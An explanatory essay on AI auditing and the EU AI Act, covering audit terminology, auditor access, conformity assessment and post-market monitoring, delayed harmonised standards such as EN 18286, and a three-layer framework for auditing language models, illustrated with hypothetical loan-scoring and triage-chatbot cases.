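# AI audits before and after deployment, and why standards alone are not enough

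## What an AI audit is and how it differs from a standard

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The practice borrows from financial auditing and from safety audits of factories, food plants and airlines. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) explains that the word comes from the Latin *auditus*, "a hearing", because Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. Academic interest in auditing algorithms grew after 2014, and in 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of hiring software.

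People use the word "audit" loosely. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that draws on a survey of hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen reports that people sometimes use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) as synonyms and sometimes use them to mean very different work. Lawmakers who demand an audit without defining the term may get a box-ticking exercise and mistake it for an investigation.

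### One loan-scoring system, five terms

A hypothetical lender wants software to score personal loan applications. The software turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 60.

A standard can exist before the lender's engineers write any code. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (1976), defined a standard as a publicly available document that is based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", has the consensus or general approval of everyone it affects, and is approved by a recognised body. A standard for credit scoring might set out how to document training data and how to test for errors. It would apply to all lenders without describing this lender's system. Experience also has to be consolidated before a committee can write it into a standard, which is one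 reason standards lag behind AI.

Certification is a written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. Our lender, for example, might obtain a certificate that it manages its data as the standard prescribes. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as demonstrating that something meets the relevant requirements. In European product law, the term means such a check before sale, by the maker or by an outside body. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates; separate certification bodies do. ISO uses "accreditation" to mean formal recognition that a certification body itself works to international standards.

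*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, the lender's data scientists run the software on 10,000 past loans and find that it would have approved 62% of the men and 55% of the women. The gap of seven percentage points is useful to know, but nobody has yet decided whether it is acceptable.

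An impact assessment examines how a system may affect people. The lender's staff talk to debt advisers and draw up a list of concerns: recent immigrants with short credit histories, applicants who cannot find out why the lender refused them, and loan officers who stop using their own judgement. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that such assessments have an open-ended result, typically a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit has an outcome such as pass or fail.

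Somebody has to set criteria before the audit. Suppose there are three: approval rates for men and women must differ by no more than five percentage points, predicted default rates must be within one point of the real ones, and staff must be able to explain every refusal. The auditor gathers evidence on each and reports that the system fails the first and passes the others. Lam and colleagues, several of whom perform such audits professionally, require criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. In their procedure, the auditor sets the scope, the auditee (the organisation under audit) hands over documents, and the auditor checks that they are accurate, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. A public report and a certificate follow.

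The auditor in this procedure does not test the software, an approach Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. They prefer it to direct testing partly because it costs less at scale and partly because auditors who run their own tests end up judging their own work. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. With either approach, the standard can supply the audit's criteria, the evaluation and the impact assessment can supply evidence, and a certificate can record the outcome.

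Published work is much messier than the invented case. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how an AI system's parts work together, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over half of the documents specified no auditor role, most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and about two thirds were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

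### Before release and after it

An ex ante audit takes place before anyone releases or deploys a system. An ex post audit takes place afterwards and can happen once, at intervals or continuously.

The main advantage of an early audit is that the auditee can still change its plans. When the lender's system fails on the approval gap in March, the engineers drop two inputs and retrain it, bringing the gap down to four points before any real applicant is harmed. An early auditor can also go back to the planning stage and ask whether the lender should build the system at all. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a set of recommendations from a University of Tokyo study group, says that external auditors may need to do this, although they mostly arrive after development.

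The March auditor cannot see how the system will perform in October. By then the lender has started advertising to delivery riders and other people with irregular incomes, who were rare among the 10,000 past loans. The gap is now nine points, although nobody has changed the software. This is drift, a change over time in how a system behaves or performs, and it can come from the users or the data as well as from the system. Ema and colleagues add that where engineers keep training a system after release, the same input can produce a different output from one month to the next, so a result that was true on the day of the audit may be false by the time somebody relies on it.

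An ex post auditor can examine live applications, complaints and the habits of loan officers. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that when outside auditors come only after deployment, remedies come late and harm can spread in the meantime. Auditors cannot check some things either before or after deployment. Ema and colleagues observe that an employer using hiring software can check how its recruits turned out but never whether the people it rejected were unsuitable. Similarly, the lender will not learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the 10,000 test loans do not help, because they had all been approved.

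If the lender buys the software instead of building it, the seller is the provider and the lender is the deployer, the one who uses the system in its own work. The provider may be the only one who knows how the system was developed, while only the deployer sees who applies. Providers of some products must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and studying data on how the product performs in use. An ex post audit can draw on that data, but the provider collects it itself.

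### Who audits, and what they get to see

Internal auditors work for the organization they audit, so they have continuous access and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. For example, the US Federal Reserve calls for evaluations of the models banks use in its supervisory letter SR 11-7, and Lam and colleagues class these evaluations as internal audits. Internal audits are less credible, though, because companies rarely publish the findings, as Verma and colleagues note, and outsiders tend not to regard the work as independent.

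A hired outside firm is more independent, but the company being audited pays it and often controls what the public learns about the results. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) gives the example of HireVue, which sells hiring assessments and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue put the final report under a non-disclosure agreement. According to Nandi, its public statement used a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that the auditors had found its products free of bias.

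Independent outsiders include journalists, academics and campaign groups, who have no obligations to the company and usually receive nothing from it. They have still produced impressive work. Nandi cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lam and colleagues hesitate to call such work auditing because the investigators lack formal access. A regulator is also an outsider, but may have the legal power to demand documents.

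Bogen describes a trade-off between independence and access, in which the people freest to criticise are often the ones who see least. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. This method is older than AI. Mökander describes a 2004 experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. An auditor could test the lender in the same way, using pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their postcode.

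Partial access, often called gray-box, adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output or a sample of internal logs. White-box access includes the model itself, with its weights, the numbers set by training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, data, documentation and internal test results that surround the model. In the loan case, black-box queries could reveal that postcodes affect the score. The weights would help an auditor work out how the model combines postcode with other inputs. Only the documents could show that the engineers knew about the effect and kept the postcode anyway.

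*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. It ranks stronger forms of access by how close they would bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access falls well short of what a rigorous audit needs. The two positions are compatible. As Casper and colleagues point out, readers cannot interpret an audit's result unless the report states what access the auditors had. A finding of no problems means little if the auditors could only send queries. Some authors now propose assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves given the auditors' access and time.

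### Audited for what?

Mökander classifies audits by the criteria they use. A technical audit checks properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety against a specification. A legal audit checks compliance with the law. If the lender operates in the United States, the relevant laws include the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending. An ethical audit checks compliance with voluntary principles that go beyond the law. For example, if the lender has promised never to make loans that push borrowers into hardship, an auditor can check whether it keeps that promise, even where the law allows such loans.

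Legal and technical audits overlap, as Mökander admits, because legal auditors need technical tests for evidence. Technical criteria can also involve a moral choice. Ema and colleagues mention two common measures of fairness, one that compares individuals (do two applicants with the same finances get the same score?) and one that compares groups (does the lender approve men and women at similar rates?). A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Testing can't determine which measure the auditor should use, so somebody has to choose before the audit starts, and a standard is one place to record the choice.

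### The proposal in its simplest form

A standard is a set of criteria shared by many products. Auditors apply those criteria to one system in one setting at one time, then repeat the audit later.

Audits and standards complement each other. According to Brundage and colleagues, safety requires adequate standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. Audits supply the evidence. Where no formal standard exists, an auditor can still measure a company against the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Mökander warns, however, that without shared criteria, outsiders struggle to verify what a company means when it announces that its system has passed an audit.

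Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, two early advocates of auditing, described it in 2021 as a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined standards, regulations or norms. The Tokyo group came to auditing through "agile governance", the idea that institutions should continually revise their rules because technology changes faster than fixed rules can. Under this approach, internal and external audits test whether the governance deserves trust. Ema and colleagues treat one year as the normal interval between audits, but would change it depending on the risk and the speed of change. They also want audit methods to be revised regularly.

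Brundage and colleagues want every finding to carry validity conditions, facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold, and to lapse when those facts change. The lender's pass in March might hold only while the cut-off stays at 60 and fewer than one applicant in ten has an irregular income. The autumn advertising campaign would then have ended the pass within weeks. Brundage and colleagues would also add event-triggered audits, which follow a new release or a serious incident rather than a schedule. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise calls for audits throughout a system's life and names finance, health care, pharmaceuticals and environmental regulation as fields that already monitor continuously.

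### How far the comparison with financial audits goes

Much of the confidence in this proposal comes from accounting. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements, and a profession grew up around this requirement. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a firm's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion that strangers rely on, without publishing the records. It also divides the work sensibly, with the company preparing a statement and someone else checking it. Brundage and colleagues suggest having the safety reports that AI developers publish about their models checked in the same way.

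AI audits differ from financial audits in several ways, and the most important for this subject is timing. Annual accounts describe a year that has ended, and nothing the company does later can change it, whereas the loan-scoring system goes on making decisions after the auditor has left. Accountants also have settled rules to audit against, while AI auditors, as Verma and colleagues stress, lack established tools and metrics. Nandi notes that financial auditors can be legally liable to third parties for what they miss, but the liability of AI auditors remains unclear.

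Financial auditing is also less reliable than the analogy implies. Before it collapsed in 2001, the energy company Enron was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. They add that audits in general have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. That judgement rests on many decades of cases, whereas Mökander found in 2023 that empirical research had not yet substantiated the claims made for or against AI audits.

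## The EU AI Act: standards, checks before sale and monitoring after it

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems much as older European laws regulate toys and medical devices. The law states what a product must achieve, expert committees write standards explaining how, and somebody checks the product before it is sold. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties have not started yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

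The Act uses the word "audit" mostly in its annexes. But Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the first draft as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under other names, with conformity assessment as the audit before sale and post-market monitoring as the audit after it. They broadly approved, with two main reservations. Lawmakers needed to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria, and they needed stronger safeguards where companies check themselves. Both reservations also apply to the final law.

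### Which systems the Act covers

The Act bans a few uses of AI and barely regulates most systems. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, explains the two ways a system can enter that class. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which approves and monitors the private firms that assess products, but they write in their own names.

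An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its purpose. Annex III lists eight areas of use, among them education, employment, law enforcement and biometrics (identifying or classifying people by their faces, voices or other bodily features). Scoring loan applicants is on the list, so the hypothetical lender's software is high-risk. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, and an existing product law already requires an outside check of that product.

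Jacobs and colleagues criticise the product route for taking too little account of the risks from AI itself. If an older law lets a manufacturer check its own product without an outside assessor, adding AI doesn't make the product high-risk under this route, however unpredictable the AI is.

A provider can also decide for itself that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider has to write down its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system.

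### From legal requirement to CE mark

Suppose the lender builds its own software, which makes it the provider as well as the deployer. It has to start from the law, where Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, which is the set of written policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to make sure it complies. None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between men's and women's approval rates.

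Harmonised standards should supply some of that detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC, to write them. The work went to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each finished standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

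The reference creates a presumption of conformity. If the lender follows the standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The lender can comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough, and it faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the method is not. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Start-ups probably gain the most from the standards, since they can seldom pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means.

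The next step is the conformity assessment. For loan scoring, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prescribes "internal control", a procedure set out in Annex VI. The lender's staff confirm that the quality management system satisfies Article 17. They judge from the technical documentation whether the software meets the requirements, then check that their design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. This resembles the indirect verification that Lam and colleagues recommend, except that there is no independent auditor.

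If the staff are satisfied, the lender signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years in case the authorities ask for it. It also applies the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers the system in an EU database. For loan scoring, the mark means that the lender has examined its own software and declared that it complies, though a borrower might assume that an outsider has examined it.

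### Who does the checking

Article 43 of the Act requires some providers to involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body |
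| The other seven areas of Annex III, including loans, hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in products that listed EU product laws cover | Whoever the product law prescribes; some manufacturers may do it alone if they apply harmonised standards to every requirement |

For biometrics, common specifications can take the place of harmonised standards. These are substitute rules that the Commission may adopt itself.

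Most of the Act's "audit" is therefore self-assessment, the only procedure it offers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. The exception is biometrics, where the provider of a face recognition system must go to a notified body as long as harmonised standards are missing. Once JTC 21 has finished the standards, this outside audit becomes optional for providers that apply all of them, who may assess themselves instead.

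A notified body is not a fully independent check either. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets the provider choose any notified body. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess, which is a milder version of Arthur Andersen's position at Enron. However, for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority acts as the notified body. The Omnibus makes another exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the notified body works on the Commission's behalf, although the provider still pays.

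The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But nobody will know how well internal control works under the Act until providers have used it for some time, and they don't have to start before December 2027.

### What follows the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a high-risk system for as long as it is in use, by collecting and analysing data on whether it still complies. The provider must write a monitoring plan before the sale, as part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to impose a single template for these plans. In the Omnibus, the European Union replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisation. That aim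 is reasonable, but without a mandatory template it will be harder to compare one lender's monitoring with another's.

A monitoring plan that recorded approval rates by sex every month would have shown the lender's gap between men and women widening from four points to nine. If the plan concentrated on default rates, the lender could have monitored carefully all year and missed the widening gap. The Act requires data relevant to compliance, but the lender largely decides which data are relevant.

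Differences in how a system treats ethnic groups are also hard to measure because this requires data on ethnicity, which European law protects especially strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under tight conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, who are often the only ones to see how a system treats real people, but it does not require them to check for bias.

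Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days if somebody has died and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination in lending could count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the lender can only report it after noticing the gap between groups and recognising that the law may forbid it. Incident reports work best for harms that are obvious when they happen, such as an injury from a faulty medical device, and worst for harms that only show up in statistics.

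Public authorities can look for themselves. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter offices, order a company to give access to its systems, and appoint independent auditors. These powers allow much deeper ex post audits than anything the Act requires before a sale, but the authorities have to choose which systems to examine. (Very large online platforms already undergo yearly audits under another law, the Digital Services Act.)

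### When a change calls for a new assessment

The Act's version of an event-triggered audit is the requirement that a provider repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The requirement applies whether the provider means to sell the modified system to new customers or the existing deployer keeps using it.

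Some systems go on learning after release, and reassessing them after every adjustment would be unworkable. The Act therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. For example, the lender could state that it will retrain its software on new repayment data every three months and describe how the software's performance may change. The retraining would then not count as a substantial modification. How well the exemption works depends on the quality of the description, which the lender itself judges in the case of loan scoring. Medical regulators have further developed the idea of exempting planned changes.

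*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a change that the rule could miss. An organisation runs a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and looks up its answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the conformity assessment, staff update the documents, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody repeats the assessment, because the underlying model is the same. The percentages are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. Paul and Nandy list other changes that alter behaviour without clearly reaching the legal threshold, such as a new prompt or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

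They may be too pessimistic about the law. The definition of a substantial modification depends on whether a change affects compliance and doesn't mention the model's weights. If a 9% error rate is no longer "appropriate" accuracy, and the provider had not planned for the update, there is a good argument that the update was a substantial modification. But somebody has to measure the error rate before anyone can make this argument. Article 9 requires continuous risk management, so the provider should be measuring it, but a single assessment before sale won't show whether the provider keeps doing so.

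A more basic problem is that the rule counts only a change to the AI system as a substantial modification. The lender's gap widened because its applicants changed, and no engineer touched the software. Drift of this kind does not trigger a new assessment, however far the gap widens. Brundage and colleagues' validity conditions would have caught it, because they can refer to the users as well as to the software. The Act relies on the lender's own monitoring to catch it.

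Paul and Nandy propose automating the monitoring. Their software looks for five signs of drift, including a shift in the system's outputs over 24 hours, an altered document collection and a new prompt. Depending on the sign, it triggers a rerun of robustness tests within four hours, a human review within 48 hours, or a full new assessment. The complete framework has 43 pass-or-fail criteria. In tests on two company systems, it reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, including three violations that could lead to fines, with about 75% less labour. Two systems is a small sample, and because the manual audit was the benchmark, the comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed. Still, the result suggests that frequent checks can take less labour than a series of full audits.

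Under the transitional rules in the Omnibus, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so even a change in its software may not end the exemption. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private lender that launches its software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never have to do a conformity assessment. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid improving them.

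### How the standards fell behind

In a brief published shortly after lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, said that JTC 21 was drafting the standards more slowly than the people involved had expected. Before it got to the contents, the committee often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover.

By October 2025 the duties for Annex III systems were less than ten months away, and the committee had not finished any of the standards for them. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC then cut the number of stages before publication and had a small group finish the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members objected, warning that the measures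 could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the Annex III duties were originally due to begin on 2 August. The database Digital Policy Alert records that, after the Commission's review, the Commission published the reference in October and EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was roughly three years after the Commission's first request and ten weeks after the original start date. Without the postponement, lenders and employers would have had to comply before any harmonised standard was in effect.

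EN 18286 supports Article 17, a limited part of the law, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate, robust or fair. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one part of a broader suite of standards. It was the only part published by the end of July.

### How far late standards caused the postponement

The Omnibus moved the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products back a year, to 2 August 2028. Most accounts attribute the delays to the standards not being ready. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), which summarises the 423 to 57 vote that passed the law, states that the purpose is to make sure "the necessary standards and support measures are in place".

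The law itself lists more causes. In recital 40, one of the numbered paragraphs giving lawmakers' reasons, the European Union blames the late arrival of standards, common specifications and alternative guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. Recital 2 adds that countries were late in creating their conformity assessment systems. Standards come first in both recitals, but neither shows how much each cause contributed.

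How much each cause mattered probably depended on the type of system. A shortage of notified bodies would have been a serious obstacle for makers of medical devices and face recognition systems. It would not have stopped a lender or an employer from assessing itself, so for them the missing standards and guidance were probably the larger problem. The official texts support calling late standards a leading cause, but not the only one.

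Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry. They also told the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in time. The duties will now start in December 2027 even if JTC 21 is late again, unless lawmakers pass another postponement.

The episode is the best evidence in this case that standards alone are not enough. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act's requirements are complete without them. Yet when the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the binding rules. In the meantime, the Act did not require anyone to audit a high-risk system, even internally.

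### Slow agreement

The delay is partly the result of how committees like JTC 21 work. They decide by consensus, which takes a long time when the members include large companies, small companies and consumer groups from many countries. Courts, customers and competitors accept the resulting standards because they were agreed this way. CEN and CENELEC could move faster in October 2025 only by weakening the consensus process, which is what the objecting members complained about.

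A committee can spend three years writing a standard, and AI changes much more in that time than toys do, so a standard for AI is more likely to be out of date when it is finished. Paul and Nandy argue that even the Act, which lawmakers proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2024, is out of date in this way. They say Articles 8 to 15 assume software that makes predictions and returns the same output for the same input, and fit poorly with systems that write text or carry out tasks for a user. A standard that interprets those articles can contain the same assumption.

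### General wording

EN 18286 applies across sectors. A bank, a hospital supplier and a maker of face recognition systems can all use it, so it can hardly set an error rate for any of them. The Act has the same limitation. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". Paul and Nandy point out that anyone who turns these phrases into a pass-or-fail test has to choose a number or a measurable substitute for bias.

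None of the three criteria in the loan example can be taken directly from the law. More specialised standards could come closer to providing such criteria, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their products. But each additional standard has to go through a committee.

### Certifying the process

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation should have if it develops or uses AI. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is similar and groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). Paul and Nandy observe that both documents set out what an organisation should do and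 deliberately leave open how to do it technically.

Suppose the lender obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March. The certifier finds that the lender has a fairness policy, that a named manager is responsible for it, and that staff follow a procedure for reviewing complaints. All of this can still be true in October, when the approval gap between men and women has reached nine points. The certificate is still accurate because it covers how the lender is managed, not how the software treats applicants.

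An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft European standard, that the AI Office found in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text of the Act. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, will fill that gap, but it also describes a management system and so has the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001. Companies must still meet the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15.

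Process standards do have advantages. A procedure for investigating complaints doesn't go out of date when the lender replaces its model, the way a numerical test might. A company that has to measure fairness every month is also more likely to find a nine-point gap than one that has never thought about it. To find out how much more likely, somebody would have to examine the systems of companies with and without certificates.

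### Value judgements in technical committees

Choosing a number is often a moral decision. A standard that allowed a five-point gap in approval rates between men and women would set how much unequal treatment Europeans should tolerate. So would a standard that required lenders to compare individuals with similar finances and ignore the gap between groups. The experts on JTC 21 were not elected to make such decisions.

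Outsiders have also found it hard to follow the committee's work. Until recently, they needed inside access to meetings or had to piece together what was happening from minutes and draft work programmes, according to the creator of a public tracking tool, writing for the AI Standards Hub. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has an inquiry on the subject. The complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the backgrounds of JTC 21's experts are.

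However, the European consumer organisation ANEC took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the Commission reviews every standard before citing it. That review is a limited safeguard, because the Commission checks whether a standard is compatible with the Act, and where the Act says "appropriate", many different numbers would be compatible.

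If JTC 21 keeps values out of its standards and leaves the size of the gap open, the choice falls to the lender, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Paul and Nandy propose that the provider declare every threshold it chooses, justify it against the wording of the law, and store the threshold and the justification with the test result. A regulator or a court can then disagree with the number, which is difficult when it is buried in a script. This seems a clear improvement, though the provider still makes the first choice.

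### The case for standards

Committees can revise standards, as defenders of standards point out, but the process is slow. The label EN 18286:2026 includes the year so that a later edition can replace it, and the Commission has already revised its request once to match the final Act. A new edition still has to win consensus and pass the Commission's review before it creates a presumption of conformity. Even if that took half as long as it did for the first edition, the old text would remain official for a year and a half after everyone had agreed to replace it.

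A stronger reply is that standards make results comparable. Without them, one lender might report the approval gap between men and women, another the gap between individuals with similar finances, and a third only its overall error rate. All three could claim to have passed an audit, and a regulator could not rank them. A shared method of measurement would solve this even if the standard set no limit on the result. Lawmakers could then decide the moral question of what limit to set later, using real figures.

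The most important reply is that somebody has to write the criteria auditors need. Mökander and colleagues say every audit should settle what the auditor examines, by which measures, and who is responsible for each step. A standard can settle all of these for thousands of companies at once, and it can also require repeated audits. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, has published a framework for conformity assessment through continuous auditing. According to Paul and Nandy, the framework is not a harmonised standard and does not specify which changes to a language model should prompt a new check.

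The Omnibus also extends the original Act's use of repeated audits by applying another part of Annex VII, on the continuing supervision of quality management systems, to AI in regulated products. In the 2021 draft that Mökander and colleagues quote, this part requires notified bodies to "carry out periodic audits" and to give the provider a report. The supplier of an AI-based medical device can therefore expect auditors to return after the sale. The lender can use EN 18286 to organise its paperwork, but no outside auditor will check its software unless it hires one or a regulator investigates.

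## Designing an audit: the three-layer framework and the AstraZeneca audit

If the lender hires an outside auditor, the two sides have to plan the audit before anybody looks at the software. They agree on the criteria and the scope, meaning the systems, departments and period that the auditor will examine. They also agree on what evidence the auditor may see, who will read the report and who must act on it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that even a thorough performance analysis is not a complete audit unless the auditee faces consequences or acts on the results.

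The criteria determine the kind of audit. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a system with fixed requirements, as in the loan example. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give enough assurance about language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. One company trains the model, and many others adapt it to jobs as different as translating contracts and advising patients, so no list of requirements could cover every use.

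They therefore propose a three-layer framework that combines both kinds of audit. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the framework to systems that produce images, audio or code.

### The three layers

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examine | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities | The trained model and its training data | One product that uses the model, and its effects on people |
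| When | Before other companies adapt the model | After the main training, before release | Before the product's release and continuously afterwards |
| Access | Staff, offices, documents and training data | The model and its training data, but not the company's internal processes | Usually queries and public documents, sometimes the input data |
| Main result | A report on weaknesses, and a record of how the developer built the model and for what uses | A report on what the model can and cannot do | Logs of the product's outputs and effects, and a public summary |

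All three layers need independent auditors, though not necessarily the same ones. A governance auditor has to understand how companies work, a model auditor has to know how to test models, and an application auditor has to know the field where the application is used, such as medicine.

A hypothetical hospital builds a triage chatbot on a general language model that it rents from the developer. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or rest at home.

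The governance auditors visit the developer. They review how it manages risk, compile a chronological record of how it built and tested the model, and establish who is responsible for what. As an example of why management matters, Mökander and colleagues note that after the MIT study of systems that classify faces by gender, the companies that built them quickly made them more accurate, which suggests that the main problem had been poor risk management rather than a technical limit.

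Suppose the governance auditors find that the developer permits medical uses only if a clinician reviews the advice, and that nobody at the company reads the error reports customers send. The developer's directors get the full report, which usually stays confidential. Regulators and customers get selected parts, so the hospital learns which uses the developer intended but may not learn that nobody will read its error reports.

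Model auditors cannot know every future use of a model, so they can test it on many tasks and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing properties that relate to a known risk, carry over into products and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs and the difficulty of extracting training data. The 2023 version also includes truthfulness, which an auditor could measure with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 fields, including health care. But a high score on TruthfulQA does not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field.

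Critics of such benchmarks also complain that models soon match ordinary people on them, after which the scores reveal little. A standard that prescribed a particular benchmark would therefore go out of date quickly.

In the example, the model auditors report that the model answers medical questions well in English and noticeably worse in Portuguese. The application auditors take this report to the hospital, along with the developer's list of permitted uses. They start with a functionality audit, checking whether the chatbot's purpose is legal and ethical and fits the model's intended uses and known limits. They ask whether a nurse reviews the advice and what happens to patients who write in Portuguese.

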